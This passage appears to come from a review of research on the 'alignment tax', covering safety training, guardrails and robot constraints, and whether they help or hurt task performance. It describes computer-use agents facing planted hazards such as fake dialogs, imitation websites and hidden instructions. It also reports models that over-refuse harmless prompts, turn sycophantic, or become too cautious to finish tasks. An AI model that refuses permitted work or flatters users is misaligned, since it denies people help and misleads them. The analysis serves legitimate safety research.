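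Some individual test scores changed more than these averages. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 6 points on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, and its gains on other tests made up for less than half of that loss. The small gains in the other two models don't show that safety training helped, because those models were also trained on maths and coding.

When the researchers left out the gradient correction, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell by about 2.5 points on MATH-500 and 1.2 on LiveCodeBench. Leaving out the practice problems lowered the same scores by about 2.5 and 3.6 points. Without those problems, the model still scored 90.6% on MATH-500, 2.2 points below its starting level, whereas Huang and colleagues' model lost 43 points on the same test after DirectRefusal. The models and training data differ, but the contrast fits the view that a model keeps more of its abilities when it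 learns from its own text.

Safety training can also make a model refuse legitimate requests, which maths and coding tests don't measure. Sun and colleagues tested for this with three sets of harmless prompts that look risky. The original model refused 4.7% of them on average. With SAVeR² it refused 47.7%, and adding training on harmless prompts reduced this to 22.3%. The safety scores in the table for the 7-billion-parameter model match the version that refused 47.7%. That version does maths as well as the original model, but it would give less help to a user with an innocent question about poisons.

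Developers face the opposite problem when they want to teach a model a new skill without losing the safety it already has. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods for doing this with a small amount of alignment data. Methods that preserved more alignment consistently taught less of the skill.

In one of their two settings, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to keep that behaviour from spreading to other subjects. "Task performance" there meant giving bad medical advice, so a conflict with alignment is unsurprising and provides little evidence of how alignment affects useful skills.

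In the other, more informative setting, a small Gemma model was trained to find greatest common divisors on examples in which users sometimes proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The users were always right, so the assistant always agreed. The model got better at maths, but it also became sycophantic, agreeing with users' wrong answers even on problems it could solve. To counteract this, the researchers had examples of an assistant correcting mistakes about capital cities.

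Simply mixing alignment examples into training was not enough. In the medical setting, giving them more weight preserved alignment but reduced task performance. A KL penalty on changes to the model's responses to the alignment examples gave a better balance. In the maths setting, a gradient correction gave the best result. It resembled the one in SAVeR², but altered the task steps to protect alignment. Azarbal and colleagues caution that results in this setting varied widely over six training runs. Still, the size of the trade-off clearly depended on the method, so the capability lost under one method doesn't show how much loss is unavoidable.

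### Joint gains without a safety-free control

Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) goes further and claims that safety and general ability rose together when the lab trained its model from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which handles text and images. The lab presents the model as evidence for its "AI-45° law", the thesis that safety and ability should advance in step.

The model first imitated long chains of thought, many written by stronger models, on subjects such as advanced maths and logic. Reinforcement learning next improved its general abilities. The lab then trained it on safety, human values and general tasks together. Later stages taught it to reason more briefly and to use web search.

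| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | SafeWork-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of four safety tests | 63.4 | 89.2 |
| MMMU (university subjects with images) | 67.2 | 70.9 |
| MathVista (maths with images) | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| Olympiad (competition problems) | 40.4 | 59.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 50.5 | 59.6 |
| GAOKAO-MM (Chinese entrance exam) | 73.1 | 78.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 86.3 | 74.9 |

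The average score on the five knowledge and reasoning tests rose from 61.2 to 68.9, and half of the gain came from the competition problems. The score on IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit requirements such as a word limit, fell by 11.4 points. The lab describes this as "no significant drop", but many users would notice a loss of that size.

Shanghai AI Lab compares its model with one that had none of the extra training, so the comparison can't show what the safety training contributed. Huang and colleagues' ordinary Qwen model gained 23 points from reasoning training alone. A suitable control would go through the same stages, with the safety and values tasks replaced by more general ones. Shanghai AI Lab also compares versions with and without the training in brief reasoning, but reports no version without safety training.

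The lab also applied most of the method to a distilled DeepSeek model, which is a better baseline because it could already reason and didn't need the imitation stage. The model lost 1.0 point on GPQA and 1.4 on MATH-500, but gained 7.1 on AIME 2024, 8.6 on LiveCodeBench and 8.0 on LiveBench, a general test. It also became much safer. These results make it unlikely that safety training unavoidably causes a large loss of capability. But the model was also trained on general tasks throughout its reinforcement learning, and that training could account for all of the gains.

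The lab explains the order of training by saying that general ability helps with safety. A more capable model understands complicated requests better and can spot the danger in them, while safety learned early tends to fade during later training on hard problems. This may well be true, but it means capability improved safety, rather than the other way round.

### Avoiding a hazard and finishing the task

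The best evidence that safety examples can improve task performance comes from Kang, Yin and colleagues' *Beyond Task Completion* (September 2026). They trained an agent that operates a computer using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Their method, SCOPE, uses ordinary tasks, tasks with a hazard, and refusals.

To make a hazard task, the researchers took an ordinary one, such as changing a browser setting, and added a trap without changing the goal. The traps were fake dialog boxes, malicious text on the screen, imitation websites, login details that the agent had no reason to use, and instructions hidden in notes. A program checked after every action whether the agent had fallen for the trap. The score for a whole run was

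r = r_c × r_s

where r_c is how much of the task the agent completed, from 0 to 1, and r_s is 1 if it never triggered the hazard and 0 if it did. An agent that gives up before achieving anything scores 0, and so does one that finishes the task through the imitation website.

A stronger model, Qwen3.7-Plus, produced the example runs. Kang and colleagues kept 2,199 successful runs of ordinary tasks. From 914 hazard tasks, they kept the 460 runs in which the model recognised the danger and still completed the task. They added 81 refusals of requests that were harmful or impossible to carry out safely.

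They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on different mixtures of these examples for the same number of training steps. They measured capability on OSWorld, a set of 361 ordinary computer tasks, and safety on OS-BLIND, a set of 300 tasks with innocent-looking instructions that can lead to harm. Attack avoidance is the percentage of OS-BLIND tasks in which the harm did not occur.

| Training examples | OSWorld success | Attack avoidance |
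| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 41.80% | 5.00% |
| Ordinary tasks | 49.03% | 6.70% |
| Ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.19% | 13.00% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.48% | 67.70% |
| Ordinary tasks and more refusals | 43.21% | 66.70% |
| Ordinary tasks, hazards and refusals | 49.72% | 66.30% |

Adding the hazard examples raised success on ordinary tasks by 4.2 points, or about 15 tasks, though chance may account for some of this. Adding the 81 refusals instead lowered success by half a point. Replacing the hazard examples in the full mixture with more refusals lowered success to 43.21%, barely above the original model, and the agent did not avoid any more attacks than before.

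Extra training can't explain the gain from the hazard examples, because every mixture had the same number of training steps, and the hazard examples took up steps that could have gone to ordinary tasks. But some of the gain may come from the variety added by 460 new runs, since an agent trained only on ordinary examples had to repeat them more often.

Hazard examples may also teach skills that refusal examples can't. In the imitation-website tasks, the agent has to notice that the page is wrong, go to the address bar, open the official site and continue the original job. This gives it practice in reading the screen before clicking and in returning to a task after an interruption. It needs both skills in ordinary work, where an unexpected dialog box or the wrong page can disrupt a task. When the agent refuses, it stops without doing the job, so it gets little practice in finishing one. Too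 many refusal examples may also teach it to give up on jobs it could have done.

If this explanation is right, harmless obstacles, such as genuine error messages, might teach the same skills as dangerous ones. Training an agent on tasks with such harmless obstacles would show whether the gain came from learning about safety or from practising on messier tasks.

The hazard examples also improved the agent's measured safety only slightly, raising attack avoidance from 6.7% to 13.0%, whereas 81 refusals raised it to 67.7%. This may be partly because the agent could avoid the training hazards and still reach a legitimate goal. In OS-BLIND, carrying out the instruction can itself cause the harm, so the agent may need to stop. The measure also favours stopping, because it counts refusing or failing the same as finishing safely.

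The two kinds of safety example did not combine well. Adding refusals lowered task success by 0.6 points without hazard examples but by 3.5 points with them. The agent trained on the full mixture avoided most attacks, but it lost most of the gain from hazard examples and did about as well on tasks as an agent trained on ordinary tasks alone (49.72% compared with 49.03%).

Kang and colleagues then gave the fully trained agent reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks. Its success rate rose to 54.17%, while attack avoidance fell only 2 points, to 64.30%. They don't report applying the same reinforcement learning to an agent trained without safety examples, so it's unclear whether the safety training helped or hindered this improvement.

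### Robots that have to arrive safely

Safety training for robots raises the same question, but the published success rates are harder to interpret. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and controls a robot directly. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) compared their safety training with an earlier method, SafeVLA, and with an unconstrained model, which received ordinary task training but no safety training.

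SafeVLA uses a safety penalty with a changing weight, λ, like many CMDP algorithms. ShieldVLA learns to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe after a given action. Training optimizes only the task reward when it can, and otherwise only pushes the robot towards safer actions. The finished robot runs without a filter.

The tests cover three navigation tasks, one in which a robot fetches an object, and one in which an arm reaches past an obstacle. All but the simplest task use a pretrained vision-language-action model, and all the results come from simulation.

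| Task | Success, unconstrained | Success, SafeVLA | Success, ShieldVLA | Safety cost, unconstrained | Safety cost, SafeVLA | Safety cost, ShieldVLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple car | 8% | 22% | 32% | 45.7 | 2.66 | 1.3 |
| TurtleBot navigation | 30% | 34% | 54% | 22.2 | 14.6 | 6.9 |
| Household navigation | 45% | 59% | 68% | 13.2 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Household fetching | 15% | 34% | 49% | 14.1 | 8.98 | 5.5 |
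| Arm reaching | 10% | 34% | 45% | 45.0 | 13.4 | 3.5 |

Both kinds of safety training had higher success rates than the unconstrained model on every task, but a run counts as a success only if the robot reaches the goal without a single safety violation. A robot that brushes against a chair and then completes its job counts as a failure. The unconstrained model might have reached the goal more often than either of the others, and Tayal and Nambi describe it as an upper bound on task performance. The table doesn't give the share of runs in which each robot reached the goal, safely or not, so it can't show whether safety training made the robots more capable.

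Some of the additional experiments partly separate safety from capability. In one, Tayal and Nambi replaced ShieldVLA's graded safety scores with a plain signal for collision or no collision. On the TurtleBot task, the average safety cost fell from 6.9 to 2.8, but success also fell, from 54% to 31%. With the arm, the cost fell from 3.5 to 1.2 and success from 45% to 25%. Since success already requires safety, robots with fewer violations should have succeeded more often if they had still been reaching their goals. They had probably become too cautious to finish, as Tayal and Nambi also conclude.

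In another experiment on the TurtleBot task, ShieldVLA's safety estimates were kept but used as a penalty, as in SafeVLA. Safety cost rose only slightly, to 7.8, while success dropped 21 points to 33%. The difference in safety seems too small to explain that drop, so the penalty probably also made the robot worse at reaching its goal. The same safety signal can therefore affect capability differently depending on how designers apply it.

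## How can one tell whether the constraint caused the gain?

Most gains reported so far have more than one possible cause. When Kang and colleagues added hazard examples to an agent's training, the agent completed more of its ordinary tasks, but the examples also made the training data more varied, and the gain may have been due to chance. A guardrail that comments on an agent's plans also gives the agent a second chance to reason about them. Comparing the agent with and without the constraint can't separate these causes, and some studies lack even that comparison.

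### Five versions of one experiment

The basic test is to run the same agent with and without the constraint, keeping the training data, computing budget and task score the same. These conditions are hard to meet. In some of the robot experiments, for example, a collision ended the episode, so part of the filtered agent's advantage came from being able to keep collecting reward.

Computing budgets matter most for language-model agents, because extra attempts alone can greatly raise their completion rate. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested agents on OSWorld, the set of ordinary computer tasks that Kang and colleagues also used. Kimi K2.5 succeeded 50.8% of the time. With up to five retries, it succeeded 62.3% of the time when told only that it had failed, and 72.7% when also told why. Roughly half of the total improvement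 therefore came from the extra attempts. If a guardrail lets an agent revise its plans, a fair comparison gives the unguarded agent similar resources.

A fair comparison of two versions can show that adding the constraint raised the score, but not which property of the constraint did so. Three more versions would help:

- An arbitrary constraint of the same size, such as a filter that blocks equally many actions at random, or a guardrail that makes equally long comments about something else.
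- An inverted constraint, which forbids what the original permits and permits what it forbids.
- A constraint with perfect safety information, such as the exact harm labels in a text game.

The made-up completion rates below, in percent, show how to read the results.

| Explanation | No constraint | Constraint | Arbitrary | Inverted | Perfect information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety information helps | 60 | 66 | 60 | 52 | 70 |
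| Any interruption helps | 60 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| A side effect helps | 60 | 66 | 60 | 56 | 60 |
| False alarms hide a benefit | 60 | 60 | 55 | 45 | 66 |

In the third row, the gain disappears when the safety information is perfect, so the original constraint must have raised the score in some other way, perhaps through false alarms that happened to remove useless actions. In the last row, a simple comparison of two versions would show no effect, although a more accurate constraint would help.

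The inverted version is the hardest to interpret because most actions are harmless, so an inverted filter blocks nearly everything, and that alone makes the agent fail. GALAD's inverted norms had a related flaw, and the version with exact harm labels was more informative.

### Feedback without its meaning

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) includes several controls of this kind. Its guardrail uses a world model, here a language model that predicts the outcome of a proposed action. If the predicted outcome is bad enough, the guardrail blocks the action and returns an explanation, and the agent must propose another. In the main tests, the same language model acted and made the predictions, so the agent had no help from a stronger model.

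The researchers used two sets of tasks. One simulates household chores. The other, HarnessAudit-Bench (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*), contains 210 harmless requests in fields such as finance and healthcare. Each request comes with limits on which tools the agent may use, which records it may open and what it may pass on. An agent gets two scores from 0 to 100, one for keeping to these limits and one for completing the task.

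On HarnessAudit-Bench, the guardrail improved all four agents' compliance with the limits by 2.7 to 10.1 points. Three agents completed less, and the fourth, Gemini-3.7-Flash, completed about the same amount. None completed more household tasks. The guarded agents also used 6.3 times as many tokens (pieces of text) on HarnessAudit-Bench, but the extra computation did not raise completion.

This leaves no gain in task performance to explain, but the researchers also tested what caused the gain in safety. They removed the guardrail's explanations or replaced them with an irrelevant remark, a damaged version of the original text, or filler of about the same length. An inverted version reversed the guardrail's predictions, so that it allowed actions it predicted to be risky and blocked the others. Finally, a sandbox version ran each proposed action in a copy of the environment and reported what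 happened. In each cell below, the first number is the safety score and the second is completion.

| Feedback | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No guardrail | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Inverted | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Sandbox | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

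For GLM-5.3-Flash, replacing the guardrail's normal explanations with empty, irrelevant or damaged ones raised safety scores and lowered completion. Irrelevant remarks had the same effect on Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 88.6 for safety and 71.9 for completion. For Gemini, all three changes lowered both scores. So the explanations weren't necessary for the safety gain in two of the three agents, but they did help the agents complete their tasks. An agent that learns why the guardrail blocked an action can look for another route without having to guess what went wrong.

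The guardrail kept its real verdict on each action and changed only the explanation, so the results don't show whether it matters which actions a guardrail blocks. A version that blocked the same number of actions, chosen at random, would test that.

All three agents had their highest safety scores under the inverted guardrail, mostly because it stopped them from doing anything. Gemini had a perfect safety score but completed less than 5% of the work. A safety score alone therefore can't show that a constraint works.

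The sandbox comes closest to perfect safety information. With it, Gemini scored 10 points higher on safety and 1.5 points higher on completion than with normal feedback. The other two agents became no safer, and Qwen scored 4 points lower on completion. The sandbox is still imperfect because it tests only the proposed action and can miss problems that develop several steps later.

Gemini's 1.5 points may also be noise. The researchers measured Qwen without a guardrail three times, as the baseline for different experiments, and its completion ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 and its safety score from 76.8 to 78.8.

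Correct warnings can fail in other ways too. In one household task, the agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and advised switching off the strip, but the simulator didn't support that action. When the agent proposed pouring again, the guardrail rated the risk below its threshold and allowed it. The run then failed both the safety check and the task.

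### A gap of fifteen tasks

Kang and colleagues' agent completed 53.19% of OSWorld's 361 tasks with hazard examples in its training and 49.03% without them, a gap of 4.16 percentage points, or 15 tasks. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ) = √( (0.250 + 0.249)/361 ) ≈ 0.037

or 3.7 points. Two equally good agents would differ by 4.16 points or more about one time in four. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 11, so one test run per agent is weak evidence of a gain.

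But both agents attempted the same tasks, and a task that both complete or both fail adds nothing to the difference. A paired comparison looks only at the tasks on which they had different results. If d is the share of such tasks and D is the difference in success rates, the standard error becomes

√( (d − D²)/n )

The table shows three ways to arrive at the same gap of 15 tasks.

| Tasks with different results | Only the hazard-trained agent succeeds | Only the other agent succeeds | Standard error | Chance of such a gap between equal agents |
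| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55 (15%) | 35 | 20 | 2.0 points | 4% |
| 109 (30%) | 62 | 47 | 2.9 points | 15% |
| 181 (50%) | 98 | 83 | 3.7 points | 26% |

Kang and colleagues don't report how often the two agents' results differed, but Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' figures for Kimi K2.5, which had a similar success rate, allow a rough estimate. They imply that two runs of the same agent differ on 15% to 30% of tasks. Kang and colleagues used a less random setting, which should make each agent more consistent, but two agents with different training probably differ more often than two runs of one agent. The gain from hazard examples is therefore uncertain even with pairing.

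Pairing runs by task helps more when an agent's results are consistent from run to run. *ComponentBench* (2026) tested how well agents operate individual parts of web pages, such as menus and date pickers. One agent passed 87% of the 278 tasks, and its two runs agreed on 94% of them. The difference in pass rate between two runs like these has a standard error of 1.4 points with pairing and 2.8 without it.

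Repeated test runs reduce the uncertainty further. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents in twelve configurations, ten times each, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even when the models were set to always choose the most likely next word, because small differences in how the hardware and software process a request can lead an agent to take different actions. The researchers warn that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be only noise.

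Averaging m runs of each agent shrinks the error from this kind of randomness by a factor of √m. For two OSWorld agents as inconsistent as Kimi K2.5, that error would fall from 2.0–2.9 points with one run each to 0.9–1.3 with five. But more runs can't make up for having too few tasks, or tasks that differ from real work.

It also can't show whether the training would work a second time. Kang and colleagues list a single random seed, the number that determines the order of the data and other chance events in training. The 15 extra tasks might be due to luck in one training run rather than a general effect of hazard examples. A convincing test would train several agents on each mixture and run each one several times.

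The same uncertainty applies to claims that a safety measure does not reduce performance. A single run on 361 tasks can easily miss a 3-point loss, so finding no significant loss is not good evidence that there was none.

### Scores that reverse the result

A constraint can raise one task score and lower another in the same set of runs. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety checks to two existing benchmarks for robot models without changing the tasks. For example, the robot should not press on anything with more than 200 newtons of force or move a nearby object by more than 5 millimetres.

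On the tabletop tasks, 15 of the 18 models succeeded more than 90% of the time, but they broke at least one safety requirement in 18% to 28% of runs. On the kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of each model's successful runs were unsafe. The model with the highest success rate on the kitchen tasks, 81.9%, ranked sixth of nine for safety.

Fan and colleagues then trained one model, π0.5, to prefer safe successes to unsafe ones. They used 607 pairs of runs, each with one safe and one unsafe run that reached the goal from the same starting position. They repeated the training with three seeds and tested each resulting model on 200 new runs. The last column is all successes minus unsafe successes.

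| Model | Success | Success without a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before safety training | 99.5% | 85.0% |
| After, average of three seeds | 98.7% | 90.5% |
| After, best seed | 100.0% | 94.5% |

Safety training lowered average success by 0.8 points if unsafe successes count, and raised it by 5.5 points if they don't. The best seed improved on both measures, but it gained only one success in 200 runs when unsafe successes count.

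Counting violations as failures favours the constrained agent, since the constraint is meant to prevent them, while ignoring them gives the unconstrained agent full credit for reaching the goal by knocking things aside. Success without a violation is probably the better measure for someone choosing a kitchen robot, but only success regardless of violations can show whether the constraint made the robot better at the task itself. Researchers therefore need to report both, which Tayal and Nambi did not do for ShieldVLA.

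Combined scores can hide a loss even more thoroughly. Liu and colleagues' overall score multiplies safety by a weighted average in which task completion counts for 70%. A simpler version, which multiplies the safety score by completion, gives these results for the predictive guardrail:

| Agent | Change in completion | Combined score, no guardrail | Combined score, guardrail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
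| Qwen3.5-27B | −1.2 | 64.2 | 70.1 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | +0.1 | 61.2 | 63.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −8.4 | 55.2 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | −4.7 | 65.1 | 66.7 |

All four agents improve on the combined score, including the one that completed 8 points less of its work. Multiplying does have one advantage in that it exposes the inverted guardrail, with which Qwen's combined score is only 12.3.

The result also depends on how strict the safety requirements are. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by the nine models broke a requirement, so all of them would score zero if only runs without a violation counted as successes. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the task makes contact unavoidable or the limit is too strict.

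### Selective reporting and weak baselines

Researchers who propose a safety method usually want to show that it is cheap as well as effective, and they choose the agents, the competing methods and the wording of the summary. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, tested DeAction, a guardrail that gives feedback to agents operating a computer. On ordinary OSWorld tasks, it changed the success rates of three agents as follows:

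| Agent | No guardrail | DeAction | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 40.7% | −2.2 |
| OpenAI CUA | 26.0% | 30.7% | +4.7 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 39.0% | 39.6% | +0.6 |

The paper's abstract describes this as "preserving or even improving task success rate". Saying that the guardrail had no clear effect would be just as accurate, because the average change is 1 point and, if each agent attempted every task once, chance could easily explain all three changes. Ning and colleagues also compared DeAction with four other defences, which lowered success by 0.7 to 3.8 points. They ran those only on OpenCUA-72B because of the cost, and DeAction's own effect on that agent was close to zero.

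*SCOUT* (2026), which also checks the actions of computer-use agents, describes a similar pattern more cautiously. Completion ranged from 43.1% to 50.0% across different kinds of safety feedback and did not consistently differ from completion without feedback, so the paper focuses on how often the agents acted unsafely. Reporting only the highest figure could have hidden the lack of a consistent effect on completion.

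*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against picking the best run after seeing the results. If an agent's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the best of five runs will on average be 1.7 points above the agent's true level. That is larger than several gains in earlier sections, including GALAD's 0.14 points in text games.

A new method can also look good because it is compared with a weak one. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) points out that popular algorithms are sensitive to their settings and that common practice produces weak statistical evidence. If a team tunes its own method carefully but runs the standard algorithm with default settings, it may mostly be measuring the benefit of tuning. Moskovitz and colleagues avoided this by tuning both methods equally, but Oh and colleagues' comparison of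 a safety filter with CPO was less even.

Randomness in training also makes it hard to tell whether the constraint caused the gain. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2018 study of five leading algorithms on six simulated robot tasks, in which changing only the random seed could produce learning curves that didn't overlap. The survey also summarises *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), which studied Atari 100k, the set of video games used to test GUARDIAN. When researchers compared only average scores from five runs per game, a change that had no effect looked like an improvement more than half the time. Several well-known improvements vanished or reversed once the analysis accounted for uncertainty.

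*Position* (2024) concludes that reliably identifying the best algorithm can take hundreds or thousands of seeds for each task. The robot experiments described earlier mostly used five to fifteen, which is enough to detect very large effects, such as the one in Dalal and colleagues' spaceship tasks, but too few to settle differences of a few percent.

Nobody seems to have measured how common weak baselines are in papers on safety methods, so it is unclear whether they are more common there than in the rest of reinforcement learning. One way to find out is for other teams to retest the methods, as Sun and colleagues did with ToolSafe's guardrail.

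## Do these cases show that safety and capability go together?

Some developers and researchers argue that safety and capability are complementary, so that progress on one helps the other. They may mean any of three things:

- Some safety constraints raise task performance.
- More capable systems are safer.
- The same research advances both safety and capability.

Nearly all the experiments with filters, norms and guardrails test only whether a constraint raises task performance. They compare an agent with and without the constraint, so they can't show whether a more capable agent would be safer. These made-up figures show how the two questions can have different answers:

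| | Tasks finished | Harmful acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak model | 40 | 10 |
| Weak model with a constraint | 45 | 6 |
| Strong model | 80 | 20 |
| Strong model with a constraint | 82 | 12 |

The constraint makes both models safer and more productive, but the strong model with the constraint still does more harm than the weak model without it.

The claim about research is broader because it concerns what a laboratory gets for its money and effort over years. Kang and colleagues wrote their hazard examples for safety, but the agent may also have learned ordinary skills from them. That bears slightly on the claim, though one result can't show how often this happens.

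### The argument for a negative tax

*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) is an essay by Cameron Berg and others at AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research. Its argument is based on competition between companies, which have enormous financial reasons to build more powerful AI. They are tempted to skip a safety technique that makes their products worse, but to keep up with competitors they have to adopt one that makes their products better. In the essay's best case, a technique would eliminate the risk of human extinction from AI and improve capability so much that no serious competitor could do without it.

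Berg and colleagues' main example is RLHF, the training of chatbots on people's preferences. They argue that the leading laboratories all use it, probably less out of concern about catastrophe than because it makes models much more useful. They also point to training that rewards each step of a model's reasoning. They suggest that an AI built to take other people's interests into account might become better at understanding and cooperating with them, though they call the idea of a negative tax, where safety measures improve capability, "fairly speculative and optimistic".

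In a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. The question is a weak test of whether the two go together, since someone who thinks they usually conflict could also disagree.

RLHF is a weaker example. Berg and colleagues compare GPT-4 with its base model, which had no RLHF, and find GPT-4 both more useful and better aligned. But usefulness and alignment overlap in this comparison, because a model that ignores its instructions is neither useful nor aligned. As with the early chatbots, the training also rewarded helpfulness, so the gain may not have come from training for harmlessness at all.

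Shanghai AI Lab's "AI-45° law" is a recommendation that developers improve safety and capability at about the same rate. The name refers to the 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability, which represents equal progress on both. The recommendation would be unnecessary if safety rose automatically with capability. The lab presents SafeWork-R1 as evidence that the two can rise together, though it reported no version without safety training for comparison.

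### One technique with two uses

A reader of Berg and colleagues' essay objected that a technique invented for safety can often serve either safety or capability. For example, an agent might review the likely consequences of each action before taking it. The agent gets better at its task by checking whether the action will work, but an additional check of whether the action is ethical slows it down slightly.

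Yang and colleagues' experiments fit this objection. Even without safety training, their rewriter produced more than half of the gain in completed tasks, perhaps because it gave the agent a second look at the problem. A developer with no interest in safety could also give an agent a second look.

The same reader doubted that RLHF itself has a negative tax. If raters rewarded only helpfulness, the model would probably be more capable, since it would refuse less. Berg and colleagues replied that the capability gain is essential to how some techniques, including RLHF, work, and that refusals account for little of the difference between GPT-4 and its base model. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection. A better test would compare a model trained to be helpful and harmless with one trained only to be helpful.

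Another reader pointed out that money spent on safety could have bought capability elsewhere. Suppose a safety technique raises a model's score by 2 points, and the same money spent on ordinary training would raise it by 5. The technique improves the model, but leaves it 3 points below what ordinary training would have achieved. Berg and colleagues answered that an alignment technique might sometimes be the cheapest way to gain an ability. The experiments with filters and guardrails rarely compare the technique with other ways of spending the same money. Kang and colleagues came closest by giving each mixture of examples the same number of training steps, though they didn't equalise the cost of producing the examples.

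A third objection is that an alignment tax could remain even if alignment research makes AI more useful on average, because a dangerous system could still be easier to build than a safe one. Berg and colleagues accepted this, but argued that techniques that improve both safety and capability would still give developers a reason to choose safer systems.

### Settings that trade safety for capability

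In an essay listed on the *Alignment Tax* page of the online forum LessWrong, Steven Byrnes argues that trade-offs between safety and capability are inevitable in artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). He compares them to a dial with "more safe but less capable" at one end and the reverse at the other.

In one of Byrnes's examples, some testing helps developers understand and improve a system, so it is worth doing for performance alone. Beyond a certain point, more testing still makes the system safer but takes staff and computers away from building the next one. Requiring people to understand and approve an AI's plans makes it safer but slower. Giving an AI money and unrestricted internet access makes it more capable, but also makes any failure more damaging. Strict obedience to laws and customs prevents some harmful actions, but also some very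 effective ones.

These examples don't prove that every system forces developers to choose between safety and capability, but it's hard to imagine one that doesn't. To avoid the choice, further testing would have to be pointless, either because everyone was already certain the system was safe or because no test could reveal the danger. In the second case, developers would still face the choice when they decided whether to release the system.

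Byrnes thinks the important question about a safety proposal is how large its tax is, because people comply more readily with a small tax than a large one. Byrnes doesn't conclude that safety is hopeless or that every proposal with a tax should be rejected. This view agrees with much of AE Studio's argument, and Berg and colleagues concede that developers using a technique with a negative tax can still face choices between a little more safety and a little more performance.

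*What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (2026) offers a formula that shows how both views can be right. It assumes that safety and capability each correspond to a direction in a model's internal representations, and that training can move the model only a limited distance B. If α is the angle between the two directions, the best available combinations satisfy

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

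where ΔS is the gain in safety and ΔC is the change in capability. The table takes B = 1 and counts a positive ΔC as a gain. (The paper describes α = 0 as an unavoidable trade-off, which fits the formula only if ΔC counts capability lost.) In each cell, the first number is the change in capability and the second is the change in safety.

| Angle α | Training for capability alone | Training for safety alone |
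| --- | --- | --- |
| 60° | +1.0 / +0.5 | +0.5 / +1.0 |
| 90° | +1.0 / 0 | 0 / +1.0 |
| 120° | +1.0 / −0.5 | −0.5 / +1.0 |

At 60°, training for safety alone makes the model more capable, which is a negative tax. But a developer who cares only about capability would stop with half of the available safety gain, and getting the other half would require giving up half of the capability gain. Competition can therefore lead developers to make models somewhat safer but then discourage further safety improvements.

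### A tax that changes with capability

Measurements of today's safety tax may not apply to more powerful systems. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) treats the tax as the ratio of required safety spending to capability spending, and asks how it changes as a technology becomes more powerful.

Some problems have a lasting solution. Builders who learn to use fire-resistant materials can use them in much larger buildings too. Other problems, such as computer security, need continual work because new technology keeps creating new ways to attack. Cotton-Barratt thinks many technologies combine the two patterns, so that the required tax peaks and then continues at a lower level.

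Suppose developers who have spent 1,000 units on capability need to spend 50 on safety. When they have spent 10,000 on capability, they need 3,000 for safety, and at 100,000 they need 5,000. The safety tax starts at 5% of capability spending, rises to 30%, and falls back to 5%. Developers who planned from a study done at the first level would budget 5% for safety and be far short when they needed 30%.

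Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax for AI to peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat better than people at most intellectual work. The experiments with robots, text games and current language models cannot test this forecast. Cotton-Barratt also notes that advances in AI might change the available trade-offs, so a high tax need not be permanent.

Developers might also reduce the safety tax by applying expensive safeguards only to the most dangerous tasks. Gooen (2026), in *can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, suggests reserving costly, specialised agents for the less than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If those tasks make up 1% of the work and cost ten times as much as usual, total costs rise by 9%, compared with 900% if every task were handled this way. The saving depends on recognising the dangerous tasks in advance, which may be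 difficult when an ordinary action, such as uploading a file, is dangerous only because of its purpose.

### Are more capable models safer?

Many safety scores rise with capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then correlated the models' capability ranking with their rankings on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

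| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
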